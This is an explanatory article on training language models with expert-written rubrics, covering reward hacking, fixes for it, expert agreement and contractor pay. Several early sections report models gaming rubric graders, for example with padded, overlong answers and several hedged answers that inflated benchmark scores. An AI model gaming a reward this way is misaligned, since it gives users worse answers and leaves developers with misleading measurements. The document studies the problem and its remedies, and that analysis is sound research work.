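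Even a perfect grader would not solve the whole problem, because the rubric may leave things out. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model with a much more accurate grader, then had strong judge models compare its medical answers with those of the untrained version. The judges chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

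The likely reason is that these rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. By the team's count, such criteria carried 90.2% of the points, while only 8.6% depended on statements being true or harmful content being absent. It is much easier to list what a good memo contains than everything that could be wrong with one. These rubrics were written by software, and the split was less extreme in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

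*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to how points are combined. If a program simply adds them up, a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several unimportant ones. Telling a patient correctly whether to go to hospital may earn no more points than reminding them to drink enough water, which is far easier.

The researchers tested this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

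As one would expect, training raised the model's score on the detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on a separate set of criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians had written these criteria to judge whether an answer gets the main decision right, and the team had kept them out of training. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

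When the team trained a model to *imitate* ready-made answers from the same collection, its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3, so the rubric data was not harmful in itself. A model learns less from imitation per hour of an expert's time, but imitation seems safer in this respect.

The two explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the loss. Changing only how the criteria were added up, not their wording, recovered about a third of it. Scores for appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. The researchers can't yet explain the rise. None of these experiments covered law, but legal advice is probably closer to medicine, since a missed deadline can outweigh everything else in an answer.

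These studies mostly used small open models, machine-written rubrics and AI judges, so a leading lab with careful expert rubrics may see less gaming than the studies found. It will probably still see some, since Meta had the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model.

### What researchers have tried

The most direct remedy is to penalise the trick. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against "weird artifacts" such as self-praise and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than a measured rate. The approach works for tricks somebody has already noticed. Writing negative criteria also takes extra time, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a lab needs more hours from people like Helen.

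The size of a penalty also matters. In *PRBench*, experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and +10 and reserved −8 to −10 for errors that make a response fundamentally invalid. Helen's −6 for an invented case falls in a milder category. If she changed it to −10, that answer would score 5 instead of 9, and its advantage would fall from −0.28 to about −0.94.

A model can offset even a large deduction by collecting more points elsewhere, so some researchers have changed how points are added up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts related criteria into groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also names a failure that cancels its points. Helen could group the deadline with the next steps, so that an answer with the wrong deadline would earn nothing for telling the client what to do next. In the medical experiment, this method raised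 the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Simply making the answers 42% shorter achieved almost nothing.

He and colleagues went further and rewarded only answers that met every criterion. Their model passed 58.1% of the tasks in their test, against 53.6% when it earned partial credit and 51.4% before training. But the test also counted only perfect answers, which favours that kind of reward. A model trained this way also learns nothing from a set of answers if none is perfect. When the medical researchers merged all their criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers got identical rewards.

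Other teams revise the rubric. *RubricArmor* repairs its defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) changes criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Yang and colleagues keep the wording but ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut raises the score every time. This improved the score the stronger grader gave by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science the larger model still lost at least 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the ordinary method. Concentrating on the criteria that best separated good answers from bad did worse than the ordinary method.

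Better graders help considerably. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the number of wrongly credited criteria fell to about a seventh of what it had been. In medicine, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15 and 21%, with no upward trend.

A lab can also train the grader on experts' judgements, which is one use for Helen's grading work. Meta paid Surge AI for people to mark each criterion as met or not and explain why. He et al. then trained a grader model to match those verdicts. Its agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on F1, a measure where 1 is perfect. *Xpertbench* uses a cheaper method, showing the grader model a few examples that an expert has already graded.

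By some measures, the best grader models are already about as good as people. Akyürek and colleagues compared grader models with legal and financial experts on 101 tasks, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Two of the models had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and the experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. But the test used answers from models that had not been trained against those graders. Lawyers may disagree with each other for many reasons, but if a grader makes the same mistake consistently, a model in training gets thousands of chances to find it.

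A lab can also stop training before the harm outweighs the gain, if it can tell when to stop. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench result at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its training score kept rising. HealthBench showed the decline because physicians had written its rubrics separately and the model had never trained on them. A lab therefore has good reason to buy some expert rubrics only for testing.

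## Does expert-made data improve models, and do experts agree?

A lab that pays Helen for a rubric could instead have a model write one in seconds. To find out whether hers is worth the extra money, the lab would train two copies of the same model, one on expert-written rubrics and one on model-written rubrics, and test both on new questions. Few researchers have done this. Most published experiments only compare a model before and after training, and companies that sell expert data ran most of them.

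### Expert rubrics against AI-written ones

The most direct comparison comes from Scale AI, which sells expert data. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. Besides the runs using expert answers and physicians' rubrics described earlier, they tried several cheaper sources of reward.

| What the model trained on | Score |
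|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| An AI grader's overall mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| The same kind of mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did 2.8 points better than rubrics a model wrote unaided, and 1.1 points worse than rubrics a model wrote after reading a reference answer. With 1,000 test questions, a gap of one point is probably noise, so I would call the physicians' rubrics and the reference-based ones a tie. The physicians' rubrics might have been expected to do better, since physicians' rubrics also set the standard for the test.

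Expertise still helped, since the trained model scored about 4 points higher when the AI-written rubrics were based on the reference answers. This suggests that a lab might need only Helen's finished answer and could have software derive the rubric from it. But the advantage depended on which model wrote the rubrics. In a separate run, GPT-4o wrote them without reference answers, and the trained model scored 34.2%, almost the same as with physicians' rubrics. A lab today would use a far stronger model than GPT-4o to write rubrics, but it would also be training a much stronger model, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

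The main experiments in the same paper used about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. Compared with training on an AI grader's overall marks, training on rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms. It also raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, by up to 7%, so some of the gain carried over to a test without rubrics. However, a model wrote all of those rubrics, so the results are good evidence for using rubrics but little evidence about the value of expert-made data.

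Handshake's AI arm, another seller, has since improved on earlier AI-written rubrics. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model draft five rubrics per question and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. They then added missing criteria and removed any that a weak or evasive answer could meet. Training Qwen3.5-9B, another small model, on 1,204 HealthBench questions with these rubrics raised its score on 500 unseen questions by 20.5% in relative terms, graded on physicians' criteria. The team didn't train a version with the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show which rubrics work better for training.

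The team also ranked eight models' answers to each task by both AI and expert rubrics, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.428, and for HealthBench it was 0.388. So training on AI rubrics improved a model by the physicians' standards even though the two kinds of rubric often ranked answers differently. This is probably because a small model makes many mistakes that any sensible rubric would catch.

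Studies that compare AI-written rubrics with human ones line by line show more clearly what the AI-written ones leave out. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from broad criteria that people had chosen. In one example, a user asked for something that couldn't be done as described. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, but the AI-written rubric was a checklist of software libraries, so it passed a misleading answer and failed an honest one.

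Results in finance vary more. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that AI-written rubrics matched 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria across three benchmarks, counting a match only if the AI-written rubric contained both the criterion and the right value for it. Some missing criteria are no loss, because the experts' rubrics in the lowest-scoring benchmark include many facts that the question didn't require.

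AI-written rubrics can also draw on earlier expert work. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that a model's rubrics came closer to human-written ones when it was first given human-written rubrics for similar questions. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend having experts review and improve AI drafts, which they expect to save a lot of time. That advice suits a company that supplies experts, but it also seems right given how much the drafts miss.

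### Training on expert-made tasks

Published gains are larger for simulated workplaces, but the comparisons are weaker. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, to do customer support at an invented online shop for computer parts. Their employer, Surge AI, built the shop, which has more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools. After one pass through 1,000 tasks with expert rubrics, the model completed 36.8% of 150 unseen tasks, up from 25.4%.

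Mercor has published a series of similar results on its APEX-Agents benchmark. In January, *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reported that training GLM 4.6 on 874 expert tasks nearly doubled its success rate from 3.8%, and tripled it in corporate law. One test task was to check whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. The original model wrote a professional-looking memo that wrongly cleared the company because it assumed the payments matched each shareholder's stake. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, calculated the payments and found that one shareholder had received too much in two different years.

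A month later, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported a bigger improvement from almost 2,000 tasks and credited the extra data. But that experiment also started from a newer model, GLM-4.7, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of more tasks. In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), training on 1,928 tasks raised the score of a still larger model, with 397 billion parameters, from 16.1% to 27.3%.

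Some of these gains carried over to other tests. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the model from the February experiment improved by 7.7 points on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, though that figure comes from a single run. The model also gained 8.0 points on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks across 32 software applications. Surge's model gained 6.8 points on Toolathlon and 7.4 on a separate test of retail customer service. Mercor found no significant change on two general tests of academic knowledge.

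None of these experiments included a model trained on the same number of tasks from cheaper workers or from software. The gains therefore combine whatever the experts contributed with the effects of practice with the tools and of the training method. Mercor's September report gives an idea of how much factors other than expert data can matter. Before any training, its engineers fixed faults in the software around a smaller model, such as missing Python packages and a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. These repairs and a few other adjustments raised the model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%, about as much as a full pass of training would have added without them.

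Mercor concluded that the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because its best algorithm change added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. I don't think the experiment supports this. Mercor varied the algorithm but used the same expert tasks throughout, so the results can't show how much training on other tasks would have added.

Much of what the models learned also looks like good working habits rather than professional knowledge. GLM-4.7 ran code in 19% of its attempts before training and 98% afterwards. The number of steps it needed per task fell from 72 to 43, partly because it stopped repeating tool calls that didn't work. On an older Mercor benchmark of professional questions, Robinson found the largest improvement in medicine, although the training tasks covered only law, consulting and corporate finance. The original model chose the right kinds of medical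 test but left out details, such as some of the veins to scan, which the trained model included. The trained model's finance score fell slightly, within the margin of error.

One experiment comes from the investment company Vanguard, a buyer of expertise rather than a seller. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. They then trained the model on about 79,000 general-knowledge questions, using a reward that combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results.

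The model found up to 6% more of the right documents than models trained on pass-or-fail scores. The finer scale may explain this gain just as well as the expertise does. Under pass-or-fail scoring, only 6.5% of the groups of attempts contained any difference for the model to learn from, compared with 44% under the combined score. Still, the experiment shows that a lab can get a lot of use out of about a hundred expert judgements.

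A small set of expert criteria can stop improving a model after a few passes through the data. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria, and the grading cost about $12. Its average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass, then fell during the fourth and fifth. At that point, a lab would probably gain more from new tasks than from further passes.

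### How often experts agree

A rubric is one expert's view of a good answer, so training on it is only as useful as that view is sound. If other experts would judge the same answers differently, the model may be learning one person's preferences.

The highest published agreement figure is 93.9%, for Scale AI's PRBench, for which 182 experts wrote 19,356 criteria across 1,100 conversations. After reviewers had edited the rubrics, Akyürek and colleagues had other experts mark whether they agreed that each criterion was accurate, relevant and well made. This measures whether experts accept a colleague's criteria, which is much easier than coming up with the same ones. It also has no meaningful chance level, since a reviewer who clicked "agree" every time would have produced 100% agreement. Helen would probably accept most of another civil rights lawyer's rubric for the detention case, even if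 her own would have given the filing deadline twice the weight.

A harder test is whether two experts who separately grade the same answer reach the same verdicts. The kappa of 0.59 between PRBench's experts, mentioned earlier, comes from a test of this kind. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if they marked criteria "met" or "not met" at their usual rates without reading anything. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. If both experts marked half the criteria as met, they would match 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.59 would mean they actually matched about 80% of the time. They would then have disagreed on about one criterion in five, even though the rubric specified what to look for.

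HealthBench is larger. For that benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 of those physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

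The 77.5% agreement is close to PRBench's, but it is less impressive because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who said "met" that often at random would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). By my arithmetic, the kappa is only about 0.36, though some cases had more than two graders, which makes this approximate. The verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, and physicians might agree more or less often on the thousands that apply to only one.

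OpenAI puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, a figure Borgohain and Mariathas quote, and gives the same range for agreement between physicians and the AI grader. Even the top of that range is below 77.5%, so presumably OpenAI calculated it differently and the two figures aren't directly comparable.

A lab can't solve this disagreement by finding better physicians. Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the individual case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones.

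When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were more than twice as high as in conversations without any uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Helen could reduce disagreement about her task by stating in the prompt which state the man lives in and when the police released him. The improvement would probably be modest, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

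ByteDance's *Xpertbench* uses revision to get experts to agree. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of its 1,346 tasks from the prompt and an expert's reference answer. An expert then revised and developed the draft, and at least one other expert in the field sent criteria back until they met the standard. Senior experts also checked about 30% of the tasks. Because the experts started from the same AI draft and negotiated over it, their consensus is not the independent agreement that a kappa from separate grading measures. ByteDance also dropped tasks where success depended on subjective preference, which makes grading more reliable but removes some of the work for which clients most need a professional's judgement.

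Experts' answers don't always fit experts' rubrics either. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on HealthBench's own criteria. This may be because a physician replying to a patient picks the two or three points that matter most, while one writing a rubric tries to think of everything.

### Errors in expert-made data

Mercor's benchmark also shows how expert rubrics can fail even after several rounds of review. In early July 2026, the company noticed that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that should have only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". For example, a model might value a company using both the mean and the median of some figure, where a banker would choose one. The rubrics only required the right answer to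 appear, so giving extra answers didn't lower the score.

The rubrics were only part of the problem. Some tasks lacked the information needed to settle on one answer, so hedging was reasonable. Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times, added the missing information to the files, and kept 240 tasks, 80 in each of the three fields, which was half the original total. Some older models lost more than 20% of their score under a new grader model that gives no credit for hedged answers. The new grader also wrongly fails more criteria than the old one did, 8.0% compared with 5.3%.

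This casts some doubt on Mercor's training results, which came from the original tasks. In the February experiment, the trained model's final answers were about three times as long as the original model's. Mercor argued at the time that the trained model was not listing extra answers in the hope that some would score, partly because the original model had often just replied that it couldn't find the files. This is fair, but a benchmark that rewards hedging this way could still account for some of the gain. The improvement on GDPval is harder to explain this way, because its judges compare whole pieces of work.

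Other teams have found faults in expert rubrics but haven't measured how common those faults are. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry tasks of another benchmark, ProfBench, because some criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted criteria without clearly explaining their priorities. The GAPS team has a stake in this criticism, since it offers a competing method in which software builds rubrics from clinical guidelines. But the criticism does apply to Helen's rubric, where the deadline's 4 points rest only on her own judgement.

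Contractors who secretly use AI are another source of bad data. One retail expert disguised chatbot-written prompts, though a single case doesn't show how common this is. The Scale AI experiment suggests that a lab might struggle to notice. If AI-written rubrics train a small model about as well as physicians' rubrics do, the lab couldn't tell from the training results that a contractor had used a chatbot, even though it would be missing the criteria that only an expert would have added.

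### A $400 hour against a $50 hour

It is reasonably well established that training on rubrics raises a model's scores on similar tasks, and there is decent evidence that some of the gain carries over to other tasks. None of these experiments tests whether an hour of a $400 attorney's time improves a model more than the same money spent on cheaper workers. A lab could test this by giving the same budget to a group of civil rights attorneys at $400 an hour and a group of recent law graduates at $50, training the same model on each group's rubrics, and asking independent lawyers to judge the results. The graduates would have eight hours for every hour the attorneys had, which they could use to write more rubrics or check each other's.

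The closest research is older and concerns simpler work. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance for Biomedical Information Extraction* (2019) discusses studies that trained software on text labelled either by experts or by crowds of ordinary workers. One 2018 study found no clear advantage for experts. The 2019 paper did find one, and its authors suggest that the difference may come from study design. They also note that their task was harder than some of those where crowds had matched experts. That would fit the idea that expertise helps mainly on difficult work, but labelling phrases in medical text is very different from writing a legal rubric.

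Two newer results give some reason to doubt the premium. Training on Surge's customer-support tasks raised Toolathlon scores by 6.8 points, and training on Mercor's tasks in law, consulting and banking raised them by 8.0. The starting models differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests a lab doesn't need lawyers to teach a model to use software well. In HealthBench, physicians were no less likely to disagree with their colleagues when grading answers within their own specialty than when grading outside it. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer the specialties, and warn that the test could have missed a real effect.

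Experts' higher pay is easiest to justify where a lower-paid worker would miss the mistake. Someone without legal training could easily write a rubric that rewards the false claim about the city's liability, and the grader model would then apply that error to every answer it graded.

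## Who is offered $400 an hour, and what do contractors earn?

A civil rights attorney could have found an offer of $90 an hour for this work in August 2026 and one of up to $400 in October. Pay varies even more across the wider market, as these advertised rates from the past 13 months show.

| Date | Who the recruiter wanted | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Startup chief executives and venture capital partners (Surge AI) | up to $1,000 |
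| November 2025 | Roles from medical secretary to film director (Mercor) | $20 to $185 |
| October 2026 | Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 |
| October 2026 | Condensed-matter physicists | up to $170 |
| October 2026 | Software engineers | up to $120 |
| October 2026 | Generalists with a degree and some experience (Mercor) | $50 to $60 |

The November figures come from Slashdot, which also reports that Mercor offered up to $200,000 for full-time positions. The generalist rate is from Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing for 10 to 20 hours a week of writing research questions and answers.

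EconoTimes puts Mercor's average for October 2026 at $110 an hour but doesn't explain the figure, which could be an average across listings, contracts or hours worked. An average across listings would give a listing for one lawyer at $400 an hour the same weight as a listing for a thousand generalists at $50.

### Five prices for similar lawyers

Mercor offered lawyers like Helen far less than $400 an hour in most of its listings. In July 2026, it offered public-interest attorneys $150 an hour to review a model's legal analysis, for about 15 hours a week over two to three weeks. The whole project would have paid $4,500 to $6,750. Another listing that month, *Legal Aid / Staff Attorney (Civil Legal Services Expert)*, offered $120 an hour for nearly the same work.

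In August, Mercor offered civil rights attorneys $90 to $100 an hour to build scenarios for a simulated workplace, write reference briefs and draft rubrics. This work is arguably harder than reviewing answers, and it required at least five years of experience, the same as the $150 job. Employment lawyers could get $100 to $150, according to Mercor's *Legal Expert*.

The fifth price was per completed task. Tallo's *Civil Rights Attorney*, a job board's copy of a Mercor listing from around May 2026, offers $1,750 to $2,150 per task. The work was to build a simulated workplace, and the listing doesn't estimate how many hours that would take. At the midpoint of $1,950, a lawyer who finished in 5 hours would make $390 an hour, and one who needed 20 would make $97.50. Tallo's summary at the top of the page wrongly gives the same amount as pay per day.

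This is consistent with Bloomberg's $400, which was a maximum, but it suggests that a civil rights attorney could expect something closer to $100 to $150 an hour that year.

### The same field on different platforms

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms by the median hourly rate in their listings. For early December 2026, the highest and lowest medians in four fields were:

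| Field | Highest | Lowest | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of these gaps reflect where the platforms hire, so the board also compares only the roles open to US residents. Among those roles, the gap is widest in a combined category of law, medicine and finance, where the median is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

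The $300 figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where no platform's median exceeds $180 in any of those three fields. Surge may have had too few law or medicine listings for the board to compare, or the combined category may include other professions, and in either case the figure isn't a going rate for lawyers.

AITraining.jobs calculated its overall median of $50 across 49 platforms and gives $35 to $150 as the typical range. The board uses public listings, not payment records, and may earn a commission when someone signs up through its links. It also can't weight a rate by the number of people who end up earning it. Low-paid projects tend to hire in bulk, so the median contractor probably earns less than the median listing offers.

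### What sets a rate

Pay seems to depend mostly on what the expert can earn elsewhere. Mercor's *Social Work Expert* listing offers $850 to $1,000 per completed task, about half of what the civil rights attorneys could get, under almost identical terms. Both listings tie pay to task quality, include a weekly bonus for top performers and are for people who use their profession's software every day. Social workers probably accept less because they earn less than lawyers elsewhere, though their tasks may also be somewhat shorter.

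Scarcity can push the rate above that minimum. A platform that needs lawyers with an active bar licence, five years of practice and experience of suing police departments has few people to choose from, and startup chief executives with free time are even rarer. Where many people qualify, the platform has little reason to pay more. Katya, the former journalist, applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three, which *你可能會是下個目標* describes as a fairly normal ratio.

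Urgency has a similar effect, but it is limited because Mercor keeps pools of candidates for short-notice projects. If 200 vetted employment lawyers are already waiting, an urgent project needn't raise the hourly rate. Mercor wanted its employment lawyers to start immediately and ideally work 40 hours a week or more, but it offered at most $150 an hour.

How much a lab can afford to pay depends on how much it reuses the work. With reuse, even $400 an hour can come to only about $10 per graded answer. But the lab has no reason to pay $400 if an equally good lawyer will do the job for $100. Pay can fall anywhere between the least the lawyer will accept, given their other options, and the most the data is worth to the lab. That range is wide enough to include all the prices above.

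Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, argues in *你可能會是下個目標* that confidentiality agreements prevent experienced contractors from bargaining for a larger share. A lawyer who has written 300 excellent rubrics can't show them to another platform or name the lab that used them. McMullen calls this silence the labs' "pricing power".

Rates also tend to fall as a project goes on. People in the industry told the investigation's reporter, Josh Dzieza, how this usually happens. A platform quotes a lab a price for a batch of data, delivers it, and waits while the lab sees how the model responds. The lab then asks for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer than the platform estimated, it cuts pay or tells contractors to work faster. Katya's third project was nearly identical to her first, but she also had to find prompts the model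 would fail on, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell.

### Lawyers' wages and court fees

The median employed lawyer in the United States earned $76.76 an hour in May 2025, and the mean was $89.35, according to Office Blues' *Lawyers*, which republishes official wage data. The top tenth earned at least about $169. A $400 offer is more than five times the median wage, while the August offer of $90 to $100 is 17% to 30% above it.

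The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) leaves out some of the best-paid lawyers because it doesn't cover the self-employed or partners in unincorporated firms. It also excludes the cost of employee benefits, so a salaried hour is worth more than the figures show. A contractor has to buy her own health insurance and gets no paid leave. She also pays all of the payroll taxes that an employer would split with her, roughly 15% of most earnings instead of just under 8%. After these costs, $95 an hour from a platform may well be worth less than $77 from an employer.

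Software engineers gain even less. The bureau puts the median wage of employed software developers at $65.38 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 an hour for coding work, based on 221 advertised rates. That figure includes offers to contractors outside the United States, so the comparison is approximate.

Civil rights lawyers can also compare $400 an hour with the fees courts award. In a Section 1983 case, a court can order the losing side to pay the winner's lawyer a reasonable fee. The judge normally multiplies the hours reasonably spent by the going rate for comparable lawyers in the area. Federal judges in New York have commonly approved between $250 and $600 an hour for experienced civil rights lawyers, so $400 is an ordinary rate by that standard.

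But a court-awarded fee is revenue for a law practice rather than personal income. It has to cover rent, paralegals, insurance and research subscriptions, and the lawyer gets it only if the client wins. Suppose a lawyer working alone spends 1,000 hours a year on such cases, 600 of them on cases the clients win. The judge disallows a tenth of those 600 hours and awards $450 for each of the remaining 540, or $243,000. After $80,000 in office costs, the lawyer has $163,000, or $163 for each of the 1,000 hours worked.

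Helen works for a legal-aid office, so the fee would go to her employer and she would receive only her usual salary. The Supreme Court held in *Blum v. Stenson* (1984) that non-profit legal organisations are also entitled to market rates, but the money goes to the organisation. A platform would pay the $400 an hour directly to Helen, who would have almost no overheads and wouldn't have to win a case to be paid. The offer is unusually good for a lawyer in her position if the platform has enough work for her.

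### Counting the unpaid hours

Suppose Helen gets one of the $400 projects and does 10 paid hours before it ends. She also spends 5 unpaid hours on the application, the AI interview, identity checks, a training course and waiting for tasks. Her effective hourly pay is:

(10 × $400) ÷ (10 + 5) = $267

That is still about three and a half times the median lawyer's wage. At $95, she would receive $950 for the same 15 hours, or $63 an hour, which is less than the median wage even before the extra taxes.

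Contractors earn more per hour worked on longer projects because most of the unpaid time comes at the start. With 40 paid hours at $400 and the same 5 unpaid hours, a contractor averages $356 an hour. With only 2 paid hours, the average falls to $114.

Applicants also spend unpaid time on applications that fail. In a listing on Tallo, Mercor estimates that the application takes 20 to 30 minutes. At that pace, someone who applied for three dozen jobs would spend 12 to 18 unpaid hours, though they could presumably reuse some material. Some openings require less. For the generalist listing, Mercor asks for a three-minute conversation with its AI interviewer, followed by a short paid assessment.

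Unpaid work can continue after the project begins. Chris, a television producer who has worked for Mercor, told Dzieza that he switched off the time tracker while he read instructions. He also switched it off when a task exceeded its target time, and kept working unpaid because he was afraid that managers would drop him for being slow. The retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours. If she had still needed eight hours but recorded only the target, she would have earned 44% of the advertised hourly rate.

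### An average week at Mercor

No platform publishes what its contractors earn in a typical week, but Mercor's totals allow a rough estimate. Its reported payments to contractors have reached $4 million a day, and about 30,000 people work through it each week:

($4 million × 7) ÷ 30,000 = about $930 per person per week

At the reported average of $110 an hour, $930 is about 8.5 hours of work. Melania Poonacha, the San Francisco hospital doctor in Bloomberg Law, does 10 hours of this work a week, though she is a single example chosen by a journalist.

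The estimate assumes that Mercor pays out the same amount seven days a week. If it pays $4 million only on working days, the average drops to $667 a week, or about 6 hours of work. The estimate also assumes that all the money goes to those 30,000 people, and it combines figures from different periods. The count of 30,000 dates from early 2026 and the hourly average from October, and Mercor has been growing fast. Slashdot reported that it was paying out just over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, which would be about $350 per person per week if 30,000 people had shared it. If the workforce had doubled by the time payments reached $4 million, the average would be $467 rather than $930.

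The $930 also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a salary of about $48,500, because the 30,000 contractors aren't the same people every week. Projects end abruptly, and some contractors then wait months for another.

A few high earners can also pull the average well above what most people earn. If two contractors in a group of ten earned $3,500 each that week, the other eight would need to average only $288 for the group's mean to be $930. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, or about $2,300 a week. A contractor quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) expected never to earn as much again. With some people earning this much, others must earn well below the average.

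A researcher at the ADM+S Centre in Australia reports that people in rich countries with doctorates or similar qualifications can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but that such tasks are rare and hard to get. Most of the people interviewed did general work such as drawing boxes on images, for as little as A$6 a day.

In a survey led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance. The survey covered data workers in general, so it can't show how lawyers and doctors are doing. Futurism, a technology news site that reported these figures, also describes a woman with an Ivy League doctorate who was living on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour.

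### From $21 to $16

The best-documented pay cut in the industry happened on a Mercor project for Meta, codenamed Musen. Contractors earned $21 an hour collecting videos from Instagram Reels and tagging their contents. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to two of the workers quoted in Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Managers had recently told them the project would run until the end of 2025.

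On 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors on the Musen project that it was ending because of "project scope changes" and removed them from its Slack workspace, where they received instructions and talked to each other. They soon received an email inviting them to a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. Business Insider described the new work as similar, while workers told Dzieza that it was exactly the same job for 24% less pay.

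One of them was Lindsay, an illustrator and graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85% of her usual work over the previous year and blamed generative AI. When she joined Nova's Slack workspace, the help and support channels were gone, workers could no longer message each other directly, and she found no team leads. Thousands of people were asking whether they could start and whether they had to retake their assessments. When one person emailed support, the message went to everyone on the project, more than a thousand people, and recipients replied to all with complaints.

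A Mercor spokesperson told Business Insider that the publication's information was "inaccurate" but wouldn't identify the error. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* quotes an email to Forbes in which Mercor defended the change as a way to give people "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". That might have been true for someone who got many more hours on Nova. A contractor who had worked 20 hours a week at $21 would have needed just over 26 hours at $16 to earn the same amount.

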